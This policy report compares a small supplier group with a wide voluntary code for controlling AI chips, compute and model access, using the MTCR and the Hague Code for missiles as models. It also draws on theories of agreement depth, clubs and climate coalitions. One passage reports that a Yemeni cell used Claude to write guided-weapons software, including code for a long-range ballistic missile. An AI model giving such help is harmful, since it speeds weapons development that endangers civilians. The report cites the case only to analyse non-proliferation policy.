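# A wide voluntary code or a small supplier group for AI compute and model access: a comparison with the missile regimes

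## Background: two missile arrangements, AI chips and AI models

Governments that want to slow the spread of a dangerous technology, and cannot or will not write a treaty, have two main options. One is a wide code, a short set of principles and reporting duties that any state may adopt. The other is a small supplier group, in which the states that make the sensitive goods agree on what they will refuse to sell and to whom. This report compares how well each would govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The relevant goods are the specialised chips that train and run AI models, the computing power that data-centre owners rent out, and access to the most capable models. A few firms in a few countries supply most of these goods.

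Missiles make a useful comparison because they have both a small supplier group and a wide voluntary code. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of 35 states that coordinate their export controls. The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (the Hague Code) is an open set of promises with 145 subscribing states. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have both supplier groups and treaties, but missiles have no comparable treaty. Rebecca Jovin, who heads the Vienna office of the United Nations disarmament secretariat, describes the Code in the Foundation for Strategic Research's *HCOC Newsletter* (2026) as the only global instrument on ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction. Similarly, no treaty limits who may buy AI chips or train a powerful model.

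### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Formal talks on missile exports began in 1983 among France, West Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a reference page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. Canada and Japan joined later. The seven countries, the G7 industrial democracies, reached an interim agreement in 1985 and announced the regime on 16 April 1987. They were first concerned with missiles for nuclear weapons, and in 1992 the group extended its aim to missiles for chemical and biological weapons.

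The 28 states that have joined since include Russia, Brazil and South Africa (all in 1995), Ukraine (1998) and, most recently, India (2016). Full members are called partners. A state can also follow the rules without becoming a partner, as an adherent. NTI lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as the adherents that the group formally recognises. China has agreed to apply the guidelines but is not a partner.

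The regime consists of two documents. The Guidelines set out a common export policy, and the Annex lists the goods, software and technology that the policy covers. According to the MTCR's website, the Annex has two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, their major subsystems (rocket stages, engines, guidance sets, re-entry vehicles), and the facilities that produce them. Category II covers less sensitive parts and materials, many with civilian uses, and complete systems that can reach 300 km with a lighter payload.

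The 500 kg and 300 km threshold applies to what a rocket can do, whatever it is for. A space launcher or research rocket above the threshold belongs in Category I along with ballistic missiles, because the same hardware could deliver a warhead. The regime does not cover manned aircraft, however much they can carry.

The MTCR's published Guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" sales of Category I goods, whatever the purpose. A government may still approve a sale on rare occasions, but it must then obtain binding undertakings from the buyer's government and take responsibility for ensuring that the item is put only to its stated use. The only outright ban is on the sale of production facilities for Category I goods, which partners have agreed not to authorise "until further notice".

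Exporting governments review Category II goods case by case, but the strong presumption of denial applies again if they judge that the buyer means to use the goods to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Guidelines list factors for officials to weigh, including the buyer's missile and space programmes, how much the item would contribute to a delivery system, how credible the stated end use is, and the risk that terrorists obtain the item. Since 2003, partners have also had to keep "catch-all" controls, which let a government stop unlisted goods if it has reason to think they will end up in a programme to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Design and production know-how gets as much scrutiny as the equipment, to the extent that national law permits.

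Each partner government decides whether to license its own exporters' sales, without a vote among the partners. For example, a steelmaker that receives a foreign order for an alloy on the Annex applies to its own government for a licence. Officials weigh the factors, and they may ask the customer for a statement of use and location, an assurance that the alloy will not go into a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, and, where possible, agreement to an inspection after delivery. They should also obtain a promise that the buyer will not pass the goods to a third country without consent. The MTCR recommends that partners seek these undertakings "in a manner consistent with their national laws and practices". If the government refuses the licence, it notifies the other partners.

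The customer may now try a steelmaker in a second partner state, which is the case the no-undercut rule addresses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, tells American exporters that the other members have agreed to consult Washington before they approve the same or a similar item for the same end user. The rule does not cover catch-all refusals, though many governments take those into account anyway. *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, a summary by the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, describes the rule as designed to stop one member from filling an order that another has refused. However, the partners have promised only to consult. The second government then decides for itself, since the Guidelines leave each transfer to its "sole and sovereign judgement".

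The rule also works only if the refusing government reports its refusal promptly. The Arms Control Association cites a 2002 audit by the US Government Accountability Office that found 65 percent of members were not reporting on time, and it says slow or missing reports remain a problem.

Two other features matter for any attempt to copy the design. First, membership gives a country no right to buy from the other partners. The Guidelines treat sales to partners and outsiders alike, and the partners have affirmed that none of them is obliged to supply technology to another. Second, the group makes all its decisions by consensus, including those on new members and changes to the Annex, so a single government can block either, as Italy did with India's application in 2015. The group has no secretariat, so the French foreign ministry circulates the papers. The partners meet once a year in a plenary,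 with separate sessions for technical experts, for licensing and enforcement officials, and for exchanging information.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Code began inside the supplier group, the MTCR, as a response to the group's limits. *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct* (Van Diepen, 2022) gives the fullest account. Van Diepen directed US missile non-proliferation policy at the State Department while the MTCR partners were drafting the Code, and his history is sympathetic. He writes that by the mid-1990s the MTCR had largely cut off the supply of technology from its own members, and that the remaining missile programmes had turned to sellers outside the group, chiefly North Korea and Chinese entities, or were learning to build for themselves. Export controls could do little about a country that made its own missiles, such as North Korea, which fired a Taepo Dong-1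 rocket over Japan in August 1998.

Several European partners wanted to address the demand for missiles as well as the supply, and to answer the complaint that such a small group lacked legitimacy. Britain suggested a code of conduct. The United States had regarded such ideas as unrealistic and a distraction from export controls, but it dropped its opposition around mid-1999.

The partners agreed a first draft in Helsinki in October 2000 and a fuller one in Ottawa in September 2001, then handed the text to France, which opened the talks to all states. Eighty-six countries attended a session in Paris in February 2002, and 96 attended one in Madrid that June. The wider group changed the text in Paris, toning down its references to existing non-proliferation treaties and weakening the "incentives" for states that give up missiles to "cooperation". Denmark issued the final version, and 93 states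 subscribed when the Code came into being in The Hague on 25 and 26 November 2002.

According to Van Diepen, the drafters wanted a text that every country could carry out, with or without missiles, and they wanted to finish it soon. They also wanted to avoid legitimising worrying missile programmes or weakening the MTCR. They could not ban missiles, because states that relied on them would not sign, but accepting everyone's missiles would have encouraged more of them. They therefore asked possessors for "maximum possible restraint" and asked everyone to help curb the spread. They did not endorse the MTCR by name, because many of the states they hoped to attract would not have signed, and referred only to strengthening "multilateral disarmament and non-proliferation mechanisms".

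The Foundation for Strategic Research's *Key documents about the HCoC* reproduces the full text, which is short. Subscribing states promise to show restraint in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce their holdings "where possible". They promise to abide by three space treaties from the 1960s and 1970s. They also promise not to assist missile programmes in countries that may be seeking weapons of mass destruction in breach of their treaty obligations. None of these promises has a numerical target or a timetable.

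The reporting duties are more concrete. Each year a subscriber outlines its policies on ballistic missiles and space launchers, and reports the number and general type of those it launched the year before. Before each launch or test flight, it notifies the other subscribers of the type of vehicle, the planned time window, the launch area and the direction of flight. Inviting foreign observers to a launch site is optional.

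The burden on most members is very light. Héau and Maitre, in a survey of the Code in Africa, write that subscription is free and that a state without missiles can submit a standard nil form. Van Diepen notes that the drafters had states declare "policies" rather than "programmes" so that states without missiles would have something to declare. In return, a subscriber can read other subscribers' declarations and notices on a restricted website that Austria runs. Even so, Héau and Maitre report that few African subscribers submit their annual declarations.

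The Code has no list of goods like the Annex, and its only rule on exports is the general duty not to help suspect programmes. NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct (HCOC)* notes that the Code provides for no inspections or sanctions. Subscribers may keep their missiles and build new ones. The Code also leaves out cruise missiles and drones, which the MTCR covers. Diplomats and experts discussed this gap at a Vienna meeting described in *Workshop Highlights the Evolving Role of HCoC for Global Security* (2026), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP).

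The Code's rules on launch notices are also looser than they look. The Foundation for Strategic Research's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) observes that the Code sets no deadline for notices and doesn't firmly define the missiles for which states should send them. In July 2026 China, which has never subscribed to the Code, tested a submarine-launched missile that came down in the Pacific some 300 km east of Tonga. It had warned several countries, but the State Department complained that the notice came only hours ahead and with too little detail. On 11 August the United States and forty other governments issued a statement, published by the Finnish Foreign Ministry as *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), calling for at least 24 hours' warning. All of the signatories were subscribers to the Code, but they were asking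 for more than it requires.

The Code has 145 subscribing states, according to both the June 2026 newsletter and the August 2026 joint statement. Many descriptions give 138, which matches the German Federal Foreign Office's *List of HCoC Subscribing States* (2016), last updated in June of that year. Seven states have joined since then, most recently Qatar in March 2024. Some official pages are also out of date. *Multilateral Export Control and Non-Proliferation Regimes*, from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), still gives 139. The correction makes little difference to the comparison with a group of 35. Growth has slowed, from 93 subscribers to 130 in the Code's first six years to only 15 more in the eighteen years since. In 2024, 172 states voted for a General Assembly resolution in favour of the Code, 27 more than have subscribed to it.

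### Legal and political commitments

Neither the MTCR nor the Code is a treaty. A second common error is to call both of them treaties, or to treat the MTCR as binding law and the Code as voluntary. A treaty creates obligations under international law. States consent to it formally, often after a vote in parliament, and if one breaks it, others can demand a remedy. A political commitment is a promise between governments. Breaking it may damage a state's reputation and its partners' cooperation, but it gives nobody a legal claim. The MTCR describes itself as "an informal political understanding" that imposes no legally binding obligations, and the Code is usually called "politically binding". The MTCR also has no common system of verification, and its partners raise doubts with one another bilaterally.

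The drafters of the Code deliberately avoided a treaty. According to Van Diepen, they expected one to need formal verification, which would be hard to negotiate, and ratification, which might be hard to get. Without either, the Code took three years from the partners' first full discussion to the ceremony in The Hague. In the mid-1990s, Canada had proposed a treaty banning medium-range missiles worldwide, but found no support for it even within the MTCR.

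The two arrangements differ in how their promises affect the people who make and sell missile technology. An MTCR partner writes the Annex into its own export law, so a company that ships a listed item without a licence commits an offence at home, even though the government was under no international obligation to pass that law. The United States also backs the regime with a sanctions law. The Hague Code mostly concerns what governments do with their own missiles and what they tell each other about them, so it gives domestic courts and customs officers very little to enforce. A political promise can therefore gain force in domestic law if it is specific enough for a parliament to copy into a statute, as the MTCR's "at least 500 kg over at least 300 km" is and the Hague Code's "maximum possible restraint" is not.

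### AI chips, compute and models

A rule on AI would need terms just as definite, but the goods are harder to define. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, of the kind behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that counts as frontier this year may be ordinary the next, whereas a missile's range stays the same. Any AI threshold written today would therefore need regular revision, and under consensus rules every member would have to agree to each revision.

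Developers train such a model by using computers to process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. Training the model and running it afterwards both take computing power, or compute. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once, with very fast memory beside them. Frontier developers wire many thousands of these chips together in a single cluster. People also use the same chips for weather forecasting, drug research and ordinary office software, so their civilian market is far larger than the market for any item on the missile list.

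People can use AI chips without owning them. A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out the machines inside, by the hour or on long contracts. Remote access means using chips in another country over a network, without buying or importing them. An export rule that applies only when a chip crosses a border does not cover remote access.

Model access also comes in two forms. Most people use a frontier model through the developer's own service, sending requests over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer can see the traffic, refuse some requests and close an account. The other form is holding the weights, which lets anyone with enough chips run the model without asking permission. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Publication is practically irreversible because copies are easy to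 make and the developer cannot recall them. In distillation, which falls between the two forms, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one that it can reach only as a customer.

The Foundation for Strategic Research reports a recent case in which an engineering cell in Yemen, probably connected to the Houthi movement, used Anthropic's model Claude to write software for guided weapons. Anthropic identified three programmes, one of them for a ballistic missile with a range of at least 2,000 km. The cell could get this help without any transfer of listed missile parts. In its brief, the foundation argues that AI helps such a group mainly by shortening the cycle of design, testing and redesign. Missile export controls have long covered know-how, but a model that answers engineering questions on request is a new source of it.

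The AI supply chain has several layers. It starts with the firms that make chip-making equipment, above all the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and the firms that write chip-design software. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the processors but own no factories, so foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC manufacture them. Other companies make the high-speed memory, and advanced packaging joins it to the processor in a single unit. Server builders assemble these units into machines, which cloud providers and large technology companies install in data centres. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek buy or rent that capacity, and businesses and individuals use the finished models. Some companies work at several layers. Google, for example, designs its own chips, rents them out and trains models on them.

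Parts of this chain match the missile rules fairly well. Chip-making machines resemble the production facilities that MTCR partners have agreed not to sell at all, and the chips resemble Category II goods, which are useful to a weapons programme but also to many civilian buyers. Rented compute fits badly, because the Guidelines govern transfers to places beyond a government's jurisdiction or control, and a rented chip stays where it is. The Code's main measure, advance notice of launches, has an AI counterpart in advance notice of large training runs. But radars and satellites can detect an unannounced missile launch, whereas a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its machines are doing.

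## Breadth and depth: what theories of agreement predict

The Hague Code has about four times as many members as the MTCR, and its members promise far less. Political scientists call this a difference in breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of states an agreement covers, and depth is how far it makes those states change what they do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure depth by comparing what a treaty demands of states with what they would have done without it.

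Depth differs from compliance, which means only that states keep their promises. Suppose a country would sell a buyer 100 chips a year without an agreement. If it promises to sell at most 90 and then sells 95, it has broken its promise, but the buyer still gets five fewer chips. If it promises to sell at most 110 and sells 100, it has complied, but the buyer gets as many chips as before.

It is hard to estimate what a state would have done without an agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines, the situation when states signed or a projection of the earlier trend, and either can mislead. The START agreement cut the strategic warheads it covered by about 40 percent. That cut looks deep compared with the Cold War trend, but the Soviet Union soon dissolved, and nobody knows how many warheads Russia would have kept without a treaty.

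Export controls raise the same doubt, because a government that would refuse a sale for its own reasons adds no depth by promising its partners to refuse it. A supplier group adds depth only where it stops sales that its members would otherwise have made, including sales they would have made because a rival was about to take the order.

### Why high compliance can mislead

Downs and colleagues were answering what they call the managerial school, which included Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. The managerialists had found that states mostly keep their agreements even though other states rarely punish breaches. They attributed most breaches to vague texts, weak administrations and unforeseen social or economic change. They recommended better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness. Chayes and Chayes argued that a state planning to cheat expects to gain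 less if others will probably find out, whether or not they would impose sanctions. If they are right, a code with reporting duties and no penalties could work well.

Downs and colleagues reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done harm. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and at fifteen in a district that kept its funding. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. However, her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect members to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that governments made promises that were easy to keep.

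The underlying model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Downs and colleagues consider two countries that start with 100 percent tariffs and agree to lower them. The deeper the agreed cut, the more each country could gain by raising its own tariff again, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the deal. Each side holds back because the other would respond by returning to high tariffs for a while. In their example, a deal to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if the retaliation would last two rounds, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the payoffs and the 5 percent interest rate they chose, but deeper agreements need heavier punishments in games of this kind.

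They then look at real agreements. The first US-Soviet strategic arms accord froze the number of land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, left room for the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both sides were already planning. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, by contrast, governments made much deeper commitments over time and strengthened enforcement along with them. Either party to a dispute could block a ruling under the old trade agreement, the GATT, but under the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it, rulings and retaliation go ahead unless the members unanimously reject them.

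This evidence has limits, which the paper partly concedes. Treaties on medium-range missiles and on conventional forces in Europe made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, although the Soviet collapse makes their depth hard to judge. The argument also rests on a few prominent cases. It shows that good compliance figures cannot prove enforcement unnecessary, but not that deep agreements always need it.

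The Hague Code's long membership list is weak evidence of its effect, since a state without missiles gives up almost nothing by subscribing. The managerial school better explains the Code's missing paperwork. A government with nothing to declare gains nothing by failing to send in a blank form, so the cause is probably a busy or understaffed ministry. MTCR partners, by contrast, give up export orders and so have an incentive to cheat. The regime relies on its members' own export laws for penalties. Downs and colleagues count domestic law as a form of enforcement, and they cite European integration as a case where it made deeper cooperation possible.

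### Starting small, and Gilligan's objection

If deep promises need enforcement, one answer is to admit only states that will seldom want to break them. Downs and colleagues raise this idea at the end of their 1996 article. A few committed members can set a high standard and enforce it, and the gain may outweigh the loss from leaving others out. The article says "We do not know" whether governments must sometimes choose between a demanding agreement and an inclusive one.

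They returned to the question two years later in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998). Many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their founders eventually want, and the article offers a reason why rational governments would plan it that way. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) restates the reasoning with eleven states, ordered from the one that wants the strictest pollution limit to the one that wants the loosest. The members vote on one limit for everybody and adopt the limit preferred by the member in the middle. If all eleven join at the start, they adopt the sixth state's preferred limit. If only the five strictest join, they adopt the third state's much tighter limit. The five can then admit others once those states also prefer strict limits.

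Gilligan argues that the result depends on the rule that every member must accept the same limit. He drops that rule and lets the states bargain over separate limits. In one of his examples, five states pollute a shared resource. Without a treaty, four emit one unit each and the fifth emits two, for a total of six. A treaty among the four cleaner states lowers the total to about 3.5. A treaty among all five lowers it to about 2.2, although the fifth state cuts its own emissions by only a third. The state that proposes the treaty emits slightly more than it would under the four-state treaty, but the other three emit less because they now get something from the fifth state in return.

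Several well-known agreements fit his account. The GATT began in 1947 with 23 members, including some very protectionist states that its founders did not try to keep out. The Montreal Protocol set different levels for different countries. The trade-off comes back where states must adopt a single policy. The European Community's common external tariff forced some members to raise their duties on frozen chicken, which led to a trade fight with the United States. When European governments planned a single currency, they argued at length over whether a core group of countries should adopt it first.

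His model assumes that the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts it, so no state can stay out of a treaty among the others. He calls this assumption a limitation. In the example, the fifth state would do better outside a treaty among the other four, because it would benefit from their cuts without making any. Real agreements usually enter into force without everybody, so a reluctant state can often stay out while the others go ahead.

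Another of Gilligan's assumptions matters more for export controls. In his model, a state outside the treaty pollutes exactly as much as it would have without the treaty. But when one supplier refuses an order, the customer takes it to another, who may expand to meet the demand. Leaving out a supplier is therefore worse than leaving out a polluter. Members also have less freedom to accept different obligations, because refusals achieve little if one member may sell what the others refuse. Some differences could still work. A small producer might promise only that it will not sell more to a refused buyer than it did before, while the large producers stop selling to that buyer altogether.

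A group may also lose depth as it grows. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the GATT and the WTO, argues that an agreement could start with no conflict between size and depth and develop one as more states join. It studies these two trade bodies because they decide by consensus. Trade data suggest that both raised their members' trade most when they had the fewest members, and that the effect faded as others joined. The MTCR also decides by consensus, so it runs the same risk with each new partner. The loss of depth could be more harmful for AI chips, because their thresholds would need changing more often.

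### What a club must be able to withhold

Economists approach membership differently, by working out how large a group should be. Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, uses a swimming pool as his example. One household may find a pool too expensive. If ten households share it, each pays a tenth of the cost, but every extra household makes the pool more crowded. The group reaches its best size when the saving from one more member no longer makes up for the extra crowding. Buchanan writes that "the all-inclusive club remains too small" for goods that never become crowded.

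His theory helps to explain why the two missile arrangements are such different sizes. One more government reading launch notices takes nothing away from the others, so a notice system has no natural limit on its membership. But partners in a supplier group exchange confidential details of refused buyers and their procurement networks, and each extra partner is another place from which these could leak.

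A club also needs a way to keep outsiders from getting its benefits. *James Buchanan*, Marciano's (2021) history of the idea, quotes Buchanan's remark that a theory of clubs is "a theory of optimal exclusion, as well as one of inclusion". People hesitate to share costs if they expect others to get the same benefits without paying. Buchanan also believed that people cooperate more readily in small groups, where they adjust their behaviour to one another. In a large group, he thought, each person treats the others as part of the surroundings and sees no point in contributing.

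The economist William Nordhaus applied the idea to climate change. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) gives four conditions for a successful club: the members share something like a public good, each member gains even after paying its dues, the members can exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves, and no member wants to leave.

Countries that cut carbon emissions cannot exclude others from the benefits. In a simple model with identical countries, Nordhaus finds that no coalition of more than three is stable without penalties. Ten such countries would split into five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level. He calls this the "small coalition paradox". Two countries gain by acting together, but the agreed price rises with each new member, until individual countries prefer to leave and benefit from the others' cuts.

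His remedy is a penalty from outside the climate bargain, a uniform tariff of perhaps 2 percent on everything that members import from non-members. He contrasts this with punishments inside the bargain, such as polluting more because another country has, which also hurt the countries that impose them. In his model, a small tariff benefits the countries that charge it. He estimates that the United States would lose about $10 billion a year by staying out if all other regions joined. With a target price of up to $50 a ton of carbon dioxide, a fairly low tariff is enough to get most regions to join. The calculation assumes that governments pursue their national economic interest and that new international rules forbid retaliation against the tariff.

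A supplier group for AI has a worse version of the same problem. If it keeps a dangerous capability from spreading, every country is safer, including those that stayed outside and kept selling. If a member sells to a refused buyer, the others can retaliate within the bargain only by selling to that buyer too, which would defeat the group's purpose. Members therefore need something else to withhold from a supplier that breaks the agreement. The obvious candidates are access to their own markets and inputs that the supplier cannot do without, such as chip-making machines, design software or spare parts.

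Withholding goods from non-members costs exporters income, whereas Nordhaus's tariff brings in revenue. A member with a large chip industry therefore loses much more than one with none. Nordhaus's own example of a costly sanction is a European embargo on Russian energy companies, which would also raise energy prices in Europe. The MTCR doesn't use access to goods as an incentive to join, since membership brings no right to buy. The private benefits of joining are mainly information and a say in the rules. The Hague Code can withhold even less, essentially a password to the website where its members post their notices.

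Members can also pay others to join. *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2025) formally models Nordhaus's proposal and finds that, without payments between countries, a club has at most three members. If members pay individual non-members, up to half of all countries join, and if non-members can pay too, there is an equilibrium in which everybody joins. Nordhaus leaves out such transfers because members who can bargain over the gains can always form a new majority to take a larger share. For AI, the transfer could be guaranteed access to chips or models for countries that agree not to resell them.

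### Ten suppliers and one buyer

A made-up example shows how breadth and depth combine. Ten suppliers sell a total of 100 units a year to one buyer. Three of them, which together supply 80 units, form a group and refuse to sell. The other seven, which supply the remaining 20, stay out.

If the seven outsiders do nothing, the buyer loses 80 units. If they raise their output by half, from 20 to 30, it loses 70. If they raise it fivefold, to 100, it loses nothing. In general, if the group's share is *s* and the outsiders multiply their output by *g*, the buyer gets (1 − *s*) × *g* of its original supply. The refusal no longer reduces the buyer's supply once *g* reaches 1/(1 − *s*). That threshold is five for a group with an 80 percent share, ten for 90 percent, and two and a half for 60 percent.

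How long this takes depends on how fast the outsiders can grow. If their output grows by half every year, it reaches 30, 45, 67.5 and 101 units, so the refusal has lost its effect by the fourth year. The group has gained time, and the value of that time depends on how its members use it.

Some refused goods will also reach the buyer by resale through third countries. If a tenth of the group's 80 units arrives that way, the buyer gets another eight units and its loss falls from 70 to 62.

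Now suppose the ten suppliers adopt a code in which each promises to cut its sales to this buyer by 10 percent. If suppliers with half the supply obey, the buyer loses 5 units. If the other suppliers then raise their sales by 10 percent, it loses nothing. Even if all ten obeyed, it would lose only 10 units.

The table adds three versions of a larger group, in which four of the seven small suppliers join and the members' combined share rises to 90 percent. In all three, the remaining outsiders raise their output from 10 units to 15.

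| Arrangement | Units the buyer still gets | Units lost |
|---|---|---|
| Three suppliers refuse, outsiders stay the same | 20 | 80 |
| Three refuse, outsiders add half | 30 | 70 |
| Three refuse, outsiders add half, a tenth of the refused goods leaks | 38 | 62 |
| Three refuse, outsiders grow fivefold | 100 | 0 |
| Seven refuse everything | 15 | 85 |
| Seven agree, but only by exempting half of each member's sales | 60 | 40 |
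| Three refuse everything, four newcomers only promise not to sell more | 25 | 75 |
| Code for all ten with a 10 percent cut, suppliers of half the goods obey | 95 | 5 |

Adding members helps if the newcomers accept the full refusal, and it does harm if they weaken the rule for everyone, as Downs and colleagues feared. Gilligan's solution also works here. Four newcomers that promise only to hold their sales steady still leave the buyer worse off than the original group of three did. The gain is small, from 70 to 75, because the newcomers held little of the supply. In this example, the depth of the largest suppliers' promises matters far more than the number of members.

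All of this assumes that the units are interchangeable. In practice, an outsider's chip may be slower or need different software, so a buyer that replaces every lost unit could still be worse off. A group can also lose supply when a member leaves. If one of its three members, with 15 percent of the supply, leaves and sells freely, the remaining two hold 65 percent. Outsiders then need to expand less than threefold to make up the whole loss.

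### Why information works differently

Reporting duties avoid most of these problems. Other states can't undo a launch announcement the way another supplier can undo a refused sale by filling the order. Each additional state that reports adds to what everybody knows. Reports also become more useful when nearly all states make them, because an unannounced launch then points to one of the few that don't.

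However, the share that matters is the share of launches, which can be very different from the share of states. Suppose ten countries launch 100 rockets a year and two of them account for 80. If only the other eight send notices, 80 percent of the countries take part but the system covers 20 percent of the launches. If only the two big launchers send notices, 20 percent of the countries take part and the system covers 80 percent of the launches. The Montreal Protocol came into force with only 29 states and the European Community, but Gilligan notes that they accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. For AI, the corresponding measure would be the share of frontier models or large training runs that the notices cover. Signatures from countries where nobody trains such models would add very little to it.

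The missing states are also unlikely to be a random sample. States with secret programmes have the strongest reason to stay out or send vague notices, while states with nothing to hide lose nothing by reporting. This is another form of the orchestra problem, since the easiest reports to collect are the least informative.

Whether openness changes behaviour, as Chayes and Chayes believed, is harder to settle. Both sides cite oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but ships discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule and required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Almost every owner complied, although the tanks added expense and reduced cargo space. The managerial school attributes the success to transparency, because an inspector can see a tank much more easily than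 an illegal discharge at night. Downs and colleagues answer that the new system also let ports detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. The case supports both explanations, because officials learned from inspections which ships to stop, and detentions gave owners a reason to comply.

Detecting violations has done little good when governments have not responded to them. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships after the First World War, was seriously violated. The United States failed to notice most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it did notice or suspect. Downs and colleagues conclude that transparency matters mainly for the reaction it provokes. If so, a notice system for AI would be most useful to governments that already had something to withhold in response.

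### The two arguments as premises

The case for a small supplier group depends on every step holding, because a single failure can let the buyer obtain the goods. The parts of the case for a wide code are more loosely connected, so it could survive the failure of one, but the code's benefits come later and are harder to measure.

For a small supplier group:

1. A few states hold most of the supply. In the example, a group with 60 percent fails once outsiders multiply their output by two and a half, and a group with 90 percent only once they multiply it by ten.
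2. Those states agree on whom to refuse, and go on agreeing when a refusal costs their own companies money. Club theory suggests that they will need some benefit to withhold from a member that breaks ranks.
3. Substitutes are slow to appear. Downs and colleagues observe that the non-proliferation regime was fraying as nuclear weapons became relatively cheaper, and falling costs could do the same to controls on computing power.
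4. The goods stay where they are sold, without much resale, smuggling or remote use.
5. Suppliers can cut off one user and go on serving the others. Otherwise the refusal costs them their ordinary customers as well, and the second premise becomes harder to sustain.
6. Therefore a small supplier group can keep more of the technology from a restricted user than a wide code can.

For a wide code:

1. Many states matter, because they can host data centres, resell chips, develop models or become suppliers themselves.
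2. Openness changes conduct, either because states dislike discovery, as Chayes and Chayes held, or because other governments react to what they learn.
3. Wide consent lasts. States that helped to write a rule have less reason to call it a cartel of the rich and to build a way around it.
4. Wide commitments deepen with time. World trade and the European Union are the best evidence, since cooperation in both deepened over decades while membership grew, but governments strengthened enforcement in both along the way.
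5. Therefore a wide code will do more in the long run to shape how states develop and use the technology, even if it withholds almost nothing at first.

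## What the missile arrangements achieved

Both missile arrangements are old enough to partly test two of these premises, that suppliers will keep refusing sales at their own companies' expense and that openness changes conduct. The MTCR changed what most of its members sell. Its effect on how many countries ended up with missiles is much harder to establish, and there is hardly any evidence that the Hague Code affected that number.

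### Why exporters hold back

No treaty obliges an MTCR partner to refuse an order, so compliance depends partly on the precision of the common list. A licensing officer, an exporter and a foreign government can all check an item against the same numbers, which makes it hard to pass off a breach as a difference of opinion.

*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, by Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the main threshold to a Pentagon working group that met in June 1983. A staff member at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg, and the group settled on 500 kg. It based the 300 km range on distances in Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. It also considered an accuracy criterion, a typical miss of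 no more than 10 km, but the published threshold omits it. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) instead traces the range to the Soviet Scud missile. In both accounts, the threshold was based on a specific danger, a crude nuclear warhead in a regional war. Officials who set a threshold for AI chips would need to have an equally specific danger in mind.

The partners then put the list into national law. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged every state to have effective export controls. The resolution doesn't require states to adopt the MTCR's list, but Alberque and Wright note that the Council has based stricter controls in other resolutions on that list. Brockmann, Bromley and Héau (2022), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI),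 add that Resolution 1540 made export controls in general less controversial.

The partners also tell one another about refusals, often late, and press one another in private. In *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, written for the regime's twenty-fifth anniversary in 2012, Karp thinks the regime's greatest accomplishment may be a shared expectation that governments should refuse such sales, which a large network of national agencies now acts on in its daily work. Outsiders can't judge how well the private pressure works because the partners keep their meetings and the information they exchange confidential.

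The early record was poor. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a French firm sold guidance systems for Brazilian missiles with its government's approval, and Paris declined to intervene when the United States and Britain protested. In Karp's account, the worst offenders when the regime began were Western European countries willing to supply Saddam Hussein's Iraq with larger booster engines. By 2012 the suppliers that worried him most were North Korea and, to a lesser degree, Iran, neither of them a partner. This shift is the most convincing evidence in the regime's favour, and an example of what Downs and colleagues call depth, because some partners had been making the very sales they promised to give up.

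Russia is the large exception. It became a partner in 1995, yet in October 2010 North Korea displayed a missile, the Musudan, apparently based on a Soviet submarine missile. A later analysis found that North Korea had also relied on Russian supplies and technology for the Scud and Nodong rockets it exported. Karp writes that Russia's compliance "looks dubious or its law enforcement comical".

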